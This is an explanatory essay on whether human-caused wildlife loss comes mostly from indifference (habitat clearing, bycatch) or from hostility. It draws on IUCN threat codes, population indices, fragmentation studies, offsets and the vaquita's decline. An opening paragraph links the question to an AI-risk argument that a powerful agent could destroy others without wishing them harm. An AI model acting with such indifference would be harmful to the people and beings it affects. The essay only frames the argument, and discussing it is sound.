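# How much wildlife loss comes from indifference rather than hostility

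## What is being asked, and how harm to wildlife is recorded

Over the past few centuries, people have reduced the numbers of many wild animals and plants and driven some species to extinction. Sometimes the loss was the goal, as when ranchers trapped and poisoned wolves. Often people wanted the animal for its meat or oil, or wanted something unrelated to the animal, such as a soybean field where a forest stood. Conservation data can partly show how much of the damage came from hostility towards a species and how much from indifference to it.

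Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence ask how much wildlife loss comes from indifference because many of them argue that a powerful agent can destroy others without wishing them ill. The human treatment of other species is an obvious example, but it would be a weak one if people had mostly wiped out species they feared or hated.

### Hostility, use and side effects

Hostile killing is killing meant to reduce a species' numbers or eliminate it, usually because people see it as a pest, a danger or a rival. A sheep farmer who lays poison for wolves is doing this even without hating them, because the term refers only to the aim.

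Killing for use means killing or taking organisms because people want their bodies, products or company. Examples include whaling and trapping wild parrots for the pet trade.

A side effect is harm to a species from an activity done for another purpose, whether or not anyone foresaw the harm. A recent case is the emperor penguin, now listed as Endangered by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main global register of species at risk. IUCN projects that changes in Antarctic sea ice will halve the penguin's population by the 2080s (*Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change*, 2026). This harm counts as a side effect because people burn coal for energy, not to deprive penguins of ice.

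A rough test is how the person responsible would react to news that the species had suddenly recovered. The sheep farmer would be dismayed, the whaler would be delighted, and the owner of the coal plant would probably be indifferent.

These categories classify acts, so one species can be harmed under several of them in turn. Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, describes how commercial whaling, which killed the animals for use, devastated the sei whale. Hunting peaked between the 1950s and the 1970s. Since it stopped across most of the whale's range, the population has grown from around 15,000 mature animals to around 45,000, though it may still be 50 to 70 per cent below its 1956 level. The remaining dangers are ship collisions, fishing gear and swallowed plastic, which are side effects of other human activity.

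"Indifference" has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, it covers only harm that is a side effect, such as the harm a coal plant does to penguins. This excludes whaling, because whalers pay close attention to whales. The wide sense covers all harm except hostile killing, and it includes whaling because whalers care about whales only as a supply. The two senses need separate estimates. The side-effect share is the part of human-caused harm that consists only of side effects, and the non-hostile share adds killing for use. The choice between them matters most for species that people hunt, fish or collect.

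### Four ways of counting the loss

The share of wildlife loss that comes from indifference could be measured in recorded extinctions, threatened species, population trends or individuals killed.

Extinction is the starkest form of harm to wildlife. According to the *Living Planet Report 2026*, from the conservation organisation WWF, documented extinctions now occur at 100 or more times the rate before humans. However, the records lag badly. The slender-billed curlew, a wading bird that bred in western Siberia and wintered around the Mediterranean, has been missing since 1995, but IUCN confirmed its extinction only in October 2025, according to the article *IUCN Red List 2025*. A beetle that disappeared with its forest before any entomologist described it will never be counted.

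Threatened species are a larger and more useful sample. The IUCN Red List is a register of extinction risk. Assessors compare the evidence on each species' population and range with fixed numerical thresholds, then place it in a category from Least Concern to Extinct. Species listed as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered count as threatened. *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, by Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, traces the system from the lists that IUCN began in the early 1960s to the quantitative criteria it adopted in 1994 and last revised in 2001. The researchers, many of whom belong to IUCN's own expert network, acknowledge that it is often easier to establish that a species is in trouble than to establish why, which matters for any study of motive. The criteria let assessors assign a category even when nobody can determine the cause.

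After its December 2026 update, the IUCN Red List held 180,090 species, of which 50,633 were threatened, according to Китова (2026), in *Более 50 000 видов могут исчезнуть с лица Земли*, an article for the Ukrainian magazine Focus. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) gives the October 2025 figures as 172,620 and 48,646. The number of threatened species rose by almost 2,000 in fourteen months, but the threatened proportion stayed at about 28 per cent because assessors had added nearly 7,500 species to the list. Much of the yearly growth in the number of threatened species therefore comes from assessing more species.

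Plants made up about 45 per cent of the assessed species in the count by Akçakaya and colleagues, vertebrates 38 per cent and invertebrates 17 per cent, although press reports sometimes describe all these species as animals. Only a tiny fraction of the world's arthropods and fungi are on the list. Trees alone now account for more than 50,000 entries, according to *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026) from Botanic Gardens Conservation International (BGCI), a plant conservation charity. Plants and fungi also supply roughly 31,000 of the threatened species, about three in five. Any percentage computed from the whole Red List therefore largely reflects plants, including trees, which people rarely try to exterminate.

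Population trends can reveal a loss long before a species is in danger of extinction. The best-known measure is the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London manages with WWF. In the 2026 edition, monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians fell by an average of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022. Newspapers regularly misreport this as 73 per cent of wildlife lost or 73 per cent of species declining, and Ritchie (2026) explains both errors in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*. Of the 35,803 populations in the dataset, 50 per cent were declining, 43 per cent were increasing and 7 per cent were stable.

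The two sets of numbers are consistent because the index is a geometric mean of rates of change. Suppose one population drops from 1,000 animals to 100 while another grows from 1,000 to 1,500. The first is now 0.1 times its original size and the second 1.5 times. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.1 × 1.5, or about 0.39, which is an average fall of 61 per cent. But the total number of animals has fallen only 20 per cent, from 2,000 to 1,600, and half of the populations have grown. The real index also gives different weights to different populations. Successive editions do not form a time series. The 2022 edition gave 69 per cent and the 2024 edition 73 per cent, but the difference came almost entirely from new data and a decision to leave out non-native species, which shifted the entire trend line.

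A more basic limitation for sorting harm by motive is that the index measures only changes in animal numbers. The 73 per cent figure therefore does not show what people were trying to do, or even whether they caused a given decline.

The remaining unit is the individual animal killed. Individual deaths have no equivalent of the Red List, so estimates come from scattered sources such as fisheries statistics, hunting returns and surveys of road kill. Choosing this unit changes the results more than choosing any other, because a herring counts as much as a rhinoceros. In a tally of extinctions, the deaths of billions of herring count for nothing as long as the species survives.

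### How assessors record the cause

Of the four units, threatened species have the most systematic record of causes. Red List assessors give species threat codes, which are standard numbers for the activities that harm them. The scheme dates from 2006. *A Standard Lexicon for Biodiversity Conservation* (2008) presents a revised version and describes how Salafsky, Salzer and colleagues made the scheme by merging IUCN's list of causes with one from the Conservation Measures Partnership, a group of conservation organisations. They tested the merged scheme on 1,191 threatened bird species and 737 conservation projects and found a place in it for almost every threat.

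The scheme has eleven broad headings, including agriculture and aquaculture (2), biological resource use (5), pollution (9) and climate change and severe weather (11). Each divides into narrower codes, such as 2.1 for annual and perennial crops and 5.1 for hunting and collecting land animals. The codes classify direct threats, which are the activities that do the damage, such as logging or overfishing. Whatever lies behind an activity, such as market demand, is a "contributing factor". Salafsky and colleagues left contributing factors unclassified because the possibilities were so broad, so the scheme mostly does not record motive.

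Biological resource use is the exception. In the 2008 version, code 5.1 lumped together fur trapping, trophy hunting, predator control, persecution and accidental deaths, so that a wolf shot as vermin and a fox trapped for its pelt would have had the same number. The version that Red List assessors now use adds a third level, which separates them:

| Sub-code for hunting and collecting land animals | When it applies | Category of harm |
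|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1 Intentional use | People are after this species and want the animal or something from it | Killing for use |
| 5.1.2 Unintentional effects | People are after something else | Side effect |
| 5.1.3 Persecution/control | People want fewer of this species | Hostile killing |
| 5.1.4 Motivation unknown or unrecorded | Assessors could not tell, or did not note it | Cannot be assigned |

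The codes for gathering plants follow the same pattern. Those for fishing and logging also separate small-scale from large-scale operations, and logging has no sub-code for persecution. Bycatch, the capture of animals in fishing gear set for something else, is recorded as an unintentional effect. The sub-codes always refer to the species being assessed, so when a logging company fells a mahogany tree with a rare frog in its branches, the mahogany gets a code for intentional use and the frog gets one for unintentional effects.

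Outside heading 5 there are no such sub-codes, so the analyst has to infer the motive from the activity. This is usually easy. *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction* (Nitnaware, 2026) names water extraction and drought as pressures on freshwater snails and mussels, and it is safe to assume that people don't extract the water in order to harm them. A few codes are harder to interpret. Salafsky and colleagues' examples for dams and water management include filling wetlands to control mosquitoes, which is hostile to the mosquitoes but harms other wetland species as a side effect. Pesticides are also difficult because farm chemicals count as pollution even on the field where the farmer applies them, so the insect the farmer means to kill and the bird that eats it can receive identical codes. An analyst who treats every code outside heading 5 as a side effect will therefore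 miss some hostility, and can't tell from the codes how much.

A list of codes also doesn't show how serious each threat is relative to the others. A species may have six codes, one for the activity that is destroying it and five for minor nuisances. Assessors therefore score each threat for impact. The Government of British Columbia's *British Columbia Guide to Recovery Planning for Species at Risk* (2023), which uses the same headings, sets out one version of the method in full. The assessor estimates the threat's scope and severity. Scope is the proportion of the population that the threat can be expected to affect within ten years. Severity is the reduction the threat is likely to cause within that affected part over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, up to a hundred years. The assessor places each estimate in a band, and the two bands together give the impact. The percentages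 in the cells below are the declines in the whole population that each combination implies.

| Severity | Pervasive scope (71–100%) | Large scope (31–70%) | Restricted scope (11–30%) | Small scope (1–10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (71–100%) | Very high: 50–100% | High: 22–70% | Medium: 8–30% | Low: 1–10% |
| Serious (31–70%) | High: 22–70% | High: 10–49% | Medium: 3–21% | Low: 1–7% |
| Moderate (11–30%) | Medium: 8–30% | Medium: 3–21% | Low: 1–9% | Low: 0.1–3% |
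| Slight (1–10%) | Low: 1–10% | Low: 0–7% | Low: 1–3% | Low: under 1% |

The ratings in the cells come from multiplying the share of a population that a threat reaches by the share of those animals it removes. If both shares are between 31 and 70 per cent, the overall loss is between about 10 per cent (0.31 × 0.31) and 49 per cent (0.70 × 0.70), and the impact is rated high. The bands are wide, and assessors often choose them by expert judgement, but even a crude score is much better than counting codes, which would give a threat that could halve a species the same weight as one that affects a few individuals at the edge of its range.

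The score can also leave out the main cause of a species' decline. Red List assessors use a related method in which the timing of a threat also earns points. Under the Government of British Columbia's rules, assessors record the timing but leave it out of the calculation, and a threat that is entirely in the past gets no impact score. For the sei whale, an assessor following those rules would score ships and fishing gear but not the whaling that caused the collapse.

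## Land taken for farms, timber and buildings

Clearing land for farming is the most obvious example of harm as a side effect. A rancher who burns a forest to make pasture wants grass and has no interest in harming or using the frogs that lived there. Logging similarly harms the animals that nest in the trees. Towns and roads cover little land in total, but roads break up habitats over long distances.

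Farms take by far the most land. They covered 4,800 million hectares in 2023, more than a third of the world's land, according to *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025) from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). About 1,600 million hectares of that was cropland, and most of the rest was permanent pasture. Farms take up 44 per cent of habitable land, which excludes glaciers, deserts and other barren ground, according to the statistics website Our World in Data.

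Total agricultural land has fallen by about 2 per cent since 2001, because pasture shrank by 150 million hectares while cropland grew by 78 million. But forest is still being cleared, and scrub returning to an abandoned sheep pasture does not help a species that lives only in rainforest. Our World in Data attributes 40 per cent of tropical deforestation to beef pasture, 18 per cent to palm oil and soya, and 13 per cent to paper, wood and other forest products.

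### From a smaller forest to a missing species

Ploughing a valley immediately wipes out an orchid species that grows nowhere else. Most species have wider ranges, so some individuals survive in the remaining patches, where their prospects depend heavily on the size of the patch. In a small patch, six pairs of a forest bird can all die in one dry year or produce a run of chicks of the same sex. If a wide belt of farmland separates them from the next patch, no newcomers will replace them.

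*Understory Bird Communities in Amazonian Rainforest Fragments* shows that small fragments of forest lost a larger share of their bird species than large ones. Ornithologists netted 101 species in stretches of forest before clearing isolated them, and netted there again about 25 years later. One-hectare fragments had lost an estimated 44 to 84 per cent of their species, ten-hectare fragments 31 to 45 per cent, and hundred-hectare fragments 8 to 16 per cent.

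Even a large fragment deteriorates around its margin. Forest next to open land is hotter, brighter, windier and drier than the interior, and its large trees tend to die. Haddad, Brudvig and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Habitat fragmentation and its lasting impact on Earth's ecosystems* that about 70 per cent of the world's forest lies within a kilometre of an edge. In tropical moist forests, according to *Human degradation of tropical moist forests is greater than previously estimated*, the canopy is lower than normal for up to 350 metres inside the edge in the Americas, 400 metres in Africa and 1,500 metres in Asia. With a damaged margin of 350 metres, a square fragment of a hundred hectares, one kilometre on each side, has an intact core of nine hectares.

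Ecologists still disagree about whether breaking up a habitat does harm beyond the loss of area. Gonçalves-Souza, Chase and colleagues (2025), in *Species turnover does not rescue biodiversity in fragmented landscapes*, used data on 4,006 species of animals and plants from 37 places on six continents. In each place they compared a large continuous forest with a nearby group of fragments. Individual patches in the fragmented landscapes held 13.6 per cent fewer species on average. The fragmented landscapes as a whole held 12.1 per cent fewer, although some ecologists had hoped that different fragments would shelter enough different species to make up for the loss in each one.

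Fahrig and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2026, treating forest cover and the number of patches as separate variables, and found that the number of patches had almost no effect of its own. Martínez-Lanfranco replies in *Habitat amount control is necessary but not sufficient to resolve the fragmentation debate* that these data cannot separate the two effects. In 31 of the 37 pairs, the fragmented landscape had both less forest and more patches, and forest cover differed by five percentage points or less in only three pairs.

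An experiment can separate the effects of habitat loss from those of fragmentation, at least on a small scale. For *Landscape quality drives ecological responses to habitat loss and fragmentation* (2026), Fletcher, Smith and colleagues planted prickly pear in 27 plots in Florida, each 50 metres square, then removed some of it in different patterns. For four years they tracked the cactus bug, an insect that feeds and breeds only on the plant. Halving the remaining cactus cut the bug population by 26 to 37 per cent. Doubling the number of fragments without changing the amount of cactus cut it by 20 to 22 per cent, but only where the vegetation between patches was tall. Shortening that vegetation, which exposes the bugs as they walk between cacti, cut numbers by 29 to 34 per cent in the less fragmented plots.

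The result shows that fragmentation can do harm of its own, and that animals can decline because of what happens to land they only cross. But it comes from one insect in plots smaller than a football pitch, so it can't settle the matter for jaguars.

### Estimating the number of species lost

Ecologists usually forecast extinctions from habitat loss with the species-area relation, which rests on the old observation that larger areas hold more species, but not in proportion:

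S = cA^z

Here S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant for the region and group of species, and z measures how fast the number of species rises with area. If people clear an area a, the share of species that eventually disappears is 1 − ((A − a)/A)^z. The constant c cancels out, so the forecast depends only on the proportion of habitat lost and z.

A common choice for z, the exponent in the species-area relationship, is 0.25. Losing half the habitat leaves 0.5^0.25 = 0.84 of the species, a loss of about 16 per cent. Losing 90 per cent leaves 0.1^0.25 = 0.56, a loss of about 44 per cent. Clearing the same area eliminates more species as the habitat shrinks, because the last remnants hold species that have already gone from everywhere else.

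*Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* applies the species-area relation to the roughly 5,000 bird species that live in tropical rainforests. With z at 0.25, clearing half the forest would eventually eliminate about 800 of them. But it also gives values of z between 0.2 and 0.8 for birds, ants and plants, and across that range halving an area would eliminate 13 to 43 per cent of species.

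Forecasts of extinctions from habitat loss almost always exceed the number recorded. The conventional explanation was that many species are doomed but not yet gone. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell rejected most of that explanation in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011). They argued that ecologists draw the species-area curve from how much land they must survey to find the first individual of a species, whereas extinction requires the destruction of the last.

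If a species occupies ten of a forest's 100 equal squares, someone surveying squares at random will find it after about nine on average, but someone clearing squares at random will have to clear about 92 on average before it is gone. Using data from mapped forest plots and the ranges of American perching birds, He and Hubbell calculated that the usual forecasting method could overestimate losses by more than 160 per cent.

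The same example also supports the main reply. When 92 squares have gone, eight remain, which is close to the number a surveyor needs to find the species. A species dies out when it is absent from the land that is left, so the curve can validly be read backwards if the surviving land resembles the plots from which ecologists drew it. Axelsen, Roll, Stone and Solow defended the method, and He and Hubbell restated their objection in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*.

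Later work has treated the disagreement as a question about the pattern of clearing. Keil, Storch and Jetz (2015), in *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss*, simulated habitat loss across the actual ranges of amphibians, birds and mammals in nine large regions on four continents. Species losses were greatest when clearing moved inwards from a region's edges, in which case the share of species lost almost matched the share of land lost. They were smaller when clearing spread outwards from the centre and smallest when it was scattered at random. Reading the species-area curve backwards corresponds to inward clearing, and He and Hubbell's alternative corresponds to outward clearing. Keil and colleagues could also construct cases in which the backward reading gave the lower estimate, so the word "always" in He and Hubbell's title is wrong.

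Real clearing follows a mixture of patterns and usually begins in many places at once. Takashina and Kusumoto (2026), in *Species Extinction Curves Under Emergent Spatiotemporal Land‐Use Processes*, modelled farms and towns that appear at random points, spread and merge. Species survived longer than when clearing expanded from a single point, then disappeared more abruptly. Clearing from many points also uses up land faster, so the extinction risk per year may be higher even though the risk per hectare is at first lower. They also note Rybicki and Hanski's earlier criticism that He and Hubbell's approach can underestimate losses, because a population may collapse long before its last hectare is cleared.

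A forecast from the species-area relation therefore gives little more than an order of magnitude. The dispute is over how many species clearing land eliminates, and He and Hubbell themselves warned that their result was no reason for complacency.

### Losses that arrive late

A habitat fragment's extinction debt is the species it still holds but will eventually lose. Part of the debt calculated from species-area curves may be an artefact, as He and Hubbell argued, but species counts from fragments provide separate evidence. In *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016) assembled 385 observations from 43 studies of mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates and plants, and found that extinctions were delayed in almost every case.

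For most groups, the time a fragment took to lose half of the species it would eventually lose rose roughly with the square root of the average number of individuals per species, so a fragment with four times as many individuals of each species takes about twice as long. For tropical birds in a fragment of ten square kilometres, the fitted model gives a half-life of 351 years, but the first species disappears within ten years. Even in a fragment of 1,000 square kilometres, the first species disappears after about 32 years.

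These figures depend on some generous assumptions. The model treats isolation as sudden and permanent, with no regrowth and no life in the surrounding land. Where no one had counted species before the clearing, Halley and colleagues assumed that each fragment had once held every species now found in any of the fragments, so they may have recorded some losses that never happened.

The length of the delay also depends on the lifespan of the species. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* reports on 147 remnants of European grassland. The number of long-lived specialist plants in each remnant matched the past landscape better than the present one, which indicates an extinction debt, meaning losses still to come from past changes. Butterflies that depend on the same grassland showed no such delay after about 40 years, so they had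 already either adjusted or disappeared.

Hunting shrinks a population immediately, but a population stranded by a road or a soya field may last for generations before it dies out. Counting only recorded extinctions therefore misses losses that recent clearing will cause, and underestimates the share of wildlife loss that is a side effect of human activity.

### What farming does to vertebrates now

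More recently, in *Using the IUCN Red List to map threats to terrestrial vertebrates at global scale*, Harfoot, Johnston and colleagues (2021) combined the threat records of all 23,271 assessed species of land amphibians, birds and mammals. They divided the land into cells 50 kilometres wide and estimated, for each cell, the chance that a species picked at random there is affected by a given threat. Agriculture had the highest average chance across the three groups. For amphibians, it was the most common threat in 44 per cent of the area mapped, but for birds and mammals, hunting was the most common threat over a larger area than agriculture was.

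The maps show how many species a threat affects but not how badly. They also leave out species that a region has already lost, so a country that cleared its forests centuries ago can look safer than it was. This probably hides more farming damage in Europe than in the Amazon.

Ceaușu, Leclère and Newbold (2025) used local surveys to model species counts around the world, including species other than vertebrates. Cropland had a median of 25 per cent fewer species in mostly natural landscapes and 40 per cent fewer in heavily modified ones. Unploughed patches of original vegetation within modified landscapes had also lost 11 per cent of their species.

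*Choosing fit-for-purpose biodiversity impact indicators for agriculture in the Brazilian Cerrado ecoregion* covers the savanna of central Brazil where farmers now grow much of the country's soya. It uses a version of the species-area relation that, unlike the simple formula, assumes that farmland supports some wildlife. It estimates that by 2021 land use had put 287 vertebrate species at risk of disappearing from the region, about 13 per cent of those living there, and that farming was responsible for some 98 per cent of the potential loss. The global estimate, which allows for populations elsewhere, was 14 species, so a count of global extinctions would miss most of the damage in the region.

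### Orangutans and oil palm

A single oil palm plantation in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, can cause all three kinds of harm. The company fells forest because palm oil is profitable, and the loss of the trees where orangutans feed and nest is a side effect. Some of the surviving apes enter the plantation and eat the young palms, and people kill them as pests or out of fear, which is hostile killing. New roads and clearings also bring people close to apes that were once hard to reach. Some people then kill them for meat or catch infants to sell as pets, which is killing for use.

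For *Quantifying Killing of Orangutans and Human-Orangutan Conflict in Kalimantan, Indonesia*, researchers interviewed 6,983 people in 687 villages between April 2008 and September 2009. From the answers, they estimated that people had killed 750 to 1,800 orangutans in the previous year, and an average of 1,950 to 3,100 a year over the respondents' lifetimes. They judged these rates high enough to endanger the orangutans' survival in Kalimantan, since a female typically has one infant every seven or eight years. The lower recent figure might mean that killing had declined, that fewer orangutans were left to kill, or that people were reluctant to admit a recent crime.

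*It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans* (Davis, Mengersen and colleagues, 2013) uses interviews with more than 5,000 people in over 450 villages to examine why people kill the apes. Most people had never killed an orangutan. Those who had mostly gave reasons unrelated to conflict, and 56 per cent said they had killed the animal to eat it. This weakens the claim that plantations cause all the killing. People can hunt orangutans for food where there is no plantation, and neither survey establishes how many of the deaths would have happened without one. The link to clearing is strongest for orangutans killed as crop raiders.

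A Red List assessor would record the case as three separate threats: crop farming, intentional use and persecution. The codes don't show that a single clearing may have led to all three. They classify the immediate act, so a worker who shoots an ape among the palms adds to the total for hostile killing, although there would have been no conflict if the company had left the forest standing. Some of the recorded hostility therefore results from land use that began with indifference to the species.

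### Paying for the damage elsewhere

Apart from forbidding a project, governments' main remedy for such side effects is the biodiversity offset, in which a developer who destroys habitat pays for an equivalent gain elsewhere. More than 100 countries have offset policies, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Biodiversity Offset Multipliers*. Under a sequence called the mitigation hierarchy, the developer is supposed to avoid harm where possible, reduce what is unavoidable and, under some rules, rehabilitate the site before offsetting the damage that remains. Many policies aim for "no net loss", in which gains at least equal losses. Because the loss is certain and immediate while the gain is uncertain and slow, regulators may demand a multiplier, such as three hectares restored for every hectare destroyed.

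Whether an offset achieves no net loss depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose two grasslands of 100 hectares each are in decline, and each would lose half its area if it were neither built on nor protected. A developer builds on one and permanently protects the other. This leaves 100 hectares, the same as would have remained without the deal, so there is no net loss by that comparison. Compared with the original 200 hectares, half the grassland is gone. If neither grassland had been in decline, all 200 hectares would have remained without the deal, and the same deal would have caused a net loss of 100 hectares.

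*Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions and Achieving No Net Loss of Biodiversity* found, in both a general model and a simulation of grassland offsets in Melbourne, that offsets could achieve no net loss relative to a future without development only where biodiversity was already declining. This gives developers an incentive to exaggerate the danger to the land they offer to protect.

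In Victoria, Australia, the danger of clearing seems to have been smaller than the policy assumed. *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues, 2023) estimated what would have happened without the scheme by comparing offset sites with similar land outside it. It also compared them with sites whose owners joined later, since landowners who volunteer may look after their land better anyway. Neither comparison showed any effect from offsets meant to prevent clearing. Offsets meant to regrow woody vegetation did better in the first comparison, but the advantage shrank in the second and disappeared when the researchers excluded one unusual parcel.

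Results elsewhere are also poor. In Canada, Quigley and Harper found that 62.5 per cent of offsets ended in a net loss of habitat productivity. *Best practice mechanisms for biodiversity conservation law and policy*, a review of the legal literature, found mostly criticism of offsets and attributed their persistent failures partly to weak compliance and enforcement. For *“Biodiversity Offsetting” in Uganda’s Protected Areas*, researchers asked Uganda's electricity transmission company and its forestry authority how they had designed an offset in a forest reserve, but received no documents. The environmental assessment they did obtain mentioned no survey of the reserve before the offset began, so there was no baseline for measuring a gain.

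## Animals caught by accident in fishing

Farming harms most species by taking the land they live on, but fishing often kills animals directly, because gear set for one species also catches others. Crews sell some of this bycatch and throw much of the rest back, usually dead or dying.

A gillnet is a wall of fine nylon mesh hung in the water. A fish of the right size pushes its head through and cannot back out, because the twine catches behind its gills. Larger animals get tangled by a fin or a beak. Most of the sharks, sea lions and dolphins that run into a gillnet suffocate or drown while struggling to break free, according to Inside Climate News.

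A longline is a main line that can be tens of kilometres long, with thousands of baited hooks on short branch lines. Albatrosses grab the bait while the line is still sinking behind the ship, and the line's weight drags them under. Turtles and sharks take the bait later, at depth. A trawl is a bag-shaped net that a ship tows, often along the seabed. Shrimp trawls need a fine mesh that lets little escape, and a turtle caught in one may run out of air before the crew hauls in the net.

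### Why a few deaths matter

A population shrinks when extra deaths outnumber the animals it can add in a year. A cod lays millions of eggs, but the largest albatrosses raise at most one chick every two years. Many sharks take a decade or more to mature and then bear only a few pups at a time.

Suppose a longline boat sets 3,000 hooks a day and catches one albatross for every 30,000 hooks. Its crew sees a dead albatross once every ten fishing days. If 100 such boats each fish 200 days a year, they kill 2,000 birds annually, or 4 per cent of a population of 50,000. Few albatross populations could grow much faster than 4 per cent a year, even in ideal conditions.

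Scarcity doesn't protect these animals either. Deliberate hunting usually pays less as a species gets rarer, unless its price rises to match. But a tuna boat's crew earns its income from tuna, so it has no financial reason to stop fishing when albatrosses become scarce.

### How many animals die

In *A third assessment of global marine fisheries discards* (2019), FAO estimated that fishing crews threw back 9.1 million tonnes of catch a year between 2010 and 2014, about 11 per cent of everything they caught. Its analysts applied discard rates from observers and earlier studies to the recorded landings of each fishery. Bottom trawls accounted for almost half of the discards. Most of the discarded weight is ordinary fish, and deaths of rarer animals add little to the total.

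Estimates for seabirds and turtles are rough. Anderson and colleagues (2011) estimated that longlines kill 160,000 to 320,000 seabirds a year, and Žydelis, Small and French (2013) estimated that gillnets kill at least 400,000 more. Wallace and colleagues (2010) found reports of about 85,000 turtles caught between 1990 and 2008, but thought the true total was at least a hundred times higher because observers typically watched less than 1 per cent of the fishing.

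Estimates of marine mammal deaths depend heavily on the method. Read, Drinker and Northridge (2006) scaled up catch rates from American fisheries to the world's fleets and estimated about 650,000 deaths a year in the early 1990s, including some 308,000 whales, dolphins and porpoises. Sonne, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A global meta-analysis of gillnet bycatch of toothed whales*, instead combined published figures for 22 species and subspecies and estimated about 50,000 deaths a year in gillnets between 1990 and 2020. That total is probably too low because it omits unmonitored fisheries, and it doesn't cover other gear. Sonne and colleagues accept the older view that fishing gear catches hundreds of thousands of toothed whales a year.

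Their figures also show that the species losing the most animals are not the ones in most danger. Gillnets killed about 20,000 striped dolphins a year from a population of two million, or 1 per cent. They killed about five Māui dolphins a year off New Zealand, but 57 were left, so the loss was almost 9 per cent.

### The vaquita

The vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise, lives only in the northern Gulf of California, in Mexico. For years, most of those killed died in nets set for shrimp and food fish, according to *Exploring Trade-Offs between Fisheries and Conservation of the Vaquita Porpoise*. Fishers from a single town caught an estimated 39 to 84 a year in the early 1990s, according to a study by D'Agrosa and colleagues cited in the bycatch database entry *Phocoena sinus*. Around 2010, illegal netting revived for the totoaba, an endangered fish that grows to about the size of a vaquita.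 Its swim bladder, prized in Chinese medicine, can sell for up to $10,000 in Asia, as Martinez and Morland (2026) report in *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area*.

Methods of counting vaquitas changed as the animals disappeared. Taylor, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues (2016), in *Extinction is Imminent for Mexico's Endemic Porpoise Unless Fishery Bycatch is Eliminated*, combined sightings from a ship with underwater recordings of the porpoises' clicks. Jaramillo-Legorreta, Cardenas-Hinojosa and colleagues (2019), in *Decline towards extinction of Mexico's vaquita porpoise (Phocoena sinus)*, tracked the clicks at 46 sites every summer. Rojas Bracho (2022) and Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues (2025), in *Vaquita Research Campaign 2025*, describe later surveys that estimate only how many different animals the observers saw.

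| Year | Vaquitas | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 567 (range 177–1,073) | Whole population | Taylor and colleagues |
| 2008 | 245 (68–884) | Whole population | Taylor and colleagues |
| 2015 | 59 (22–145) | Whole population | Taylor and colleagues |
| 2015, revised | about 100 (47–191) | Whole population | Jaramillo-Legorreta and colleagues |
| 2018 | about 9 (6–19) | Whole population, projected | Jaramillo-Legorreta and colleagues |
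| 2019 | 7–15 | Different animals seen | Rojas Bracho |
| 2021 | 5–13 | Different animals seen | Rojas Bracho |
| 2023 | 8–12 | Different animals seen | Cárdenas-Hinojosa and colleagues |
| 2024 | 6–8 | Different animals seen | Cárdenas-Hinojosa and colleagues |
| 2025 | 7–10 | Different animals seen | Cárdenas-Hinojosa and colleagues |

The 2015 estimate was later raised because researchers saw at least seven vaquitas in 2017 and six in 2018. That many survivors would have been unlikely if the population had been near the bottom of the original range in 2015.

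For the recent counts, facilitators ask observers to review each sighting and assign probabilities to the number of different animals seen. The 2025 range has a 67 per cent probability and is a minimum, since observers miss many vaquitas. On a flat sea, they would spot 97 per cent of those directly on the ship's path, but only about 20 per cent in the wind and swell of much of the 2025 survey. These counts are too uncertain to show a trend, though a decline of 45 per cent a year, like that of the 2010s, would have been obvious.

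A ten-day training cruise in May 2026 had even worse weather and produced three brief sightings, according to Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues (2026), in *Report of the Campaign for Visual Observer Training and Photographing of Vaquita*. They plan the next full survey for spring 2027.

### Why the bans failed

Mongabay (2015) reports that Mexico banned gillnets in a small area in 1993, created a vaquita refuge in 2005 and promised better enforcement in 2008. In 2015 it banned gillnets throughout the vaquita's range for two years and spent $74 million compensating fishers. Jaramillo-Legorreta and colleagues found no sign that the vaquita's decline slowed. The population fell by an average of 46 per cent a year over the next three years.

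The International Committee for the Recovery of the Vaquita, a scientific panel that advises the Mexican government, met in 2025. Its report, CIRVA (2026), describes illegal gillnets in broad daylight and inspectors who watched boats loaded with them put to sea. Most permits were for small trawls, which observers rarely saw in use. Yet boats landed more than 1,000 tonnes of shrimp in 2023, which suggests that gillnets were still catching most of it. Cuarto Poder's *Presentan acciones para proteger a la vaquita marina* (2026) gives the government's count of more than 800 boat checks in 2026, but the checks matter little if inspectors let the nets through.

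Fishers also had no good substitute. CIRVA first called for alternative gear in 1999, but saw little progress between 2018 and 2024. Researchers had often tested new nets where shrimp and fish were scarce, so the catches were poor and few fishers wanted to switch. The compensation scheme paid people to stop fishing, although CIRVA had urged the government to reward those who changed gear. When officials cancelled another fishing season, fishers in one town rioted and burned ten government trucks, according to Scientific American's *Goodbye, Vaquita*.

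Vaquitas die in illegal nets that fishers set to catch totoaba for use. This doesn't require any hostility toward the vaquita, and it continues even though everyone in the trade has known about the danger for decades.

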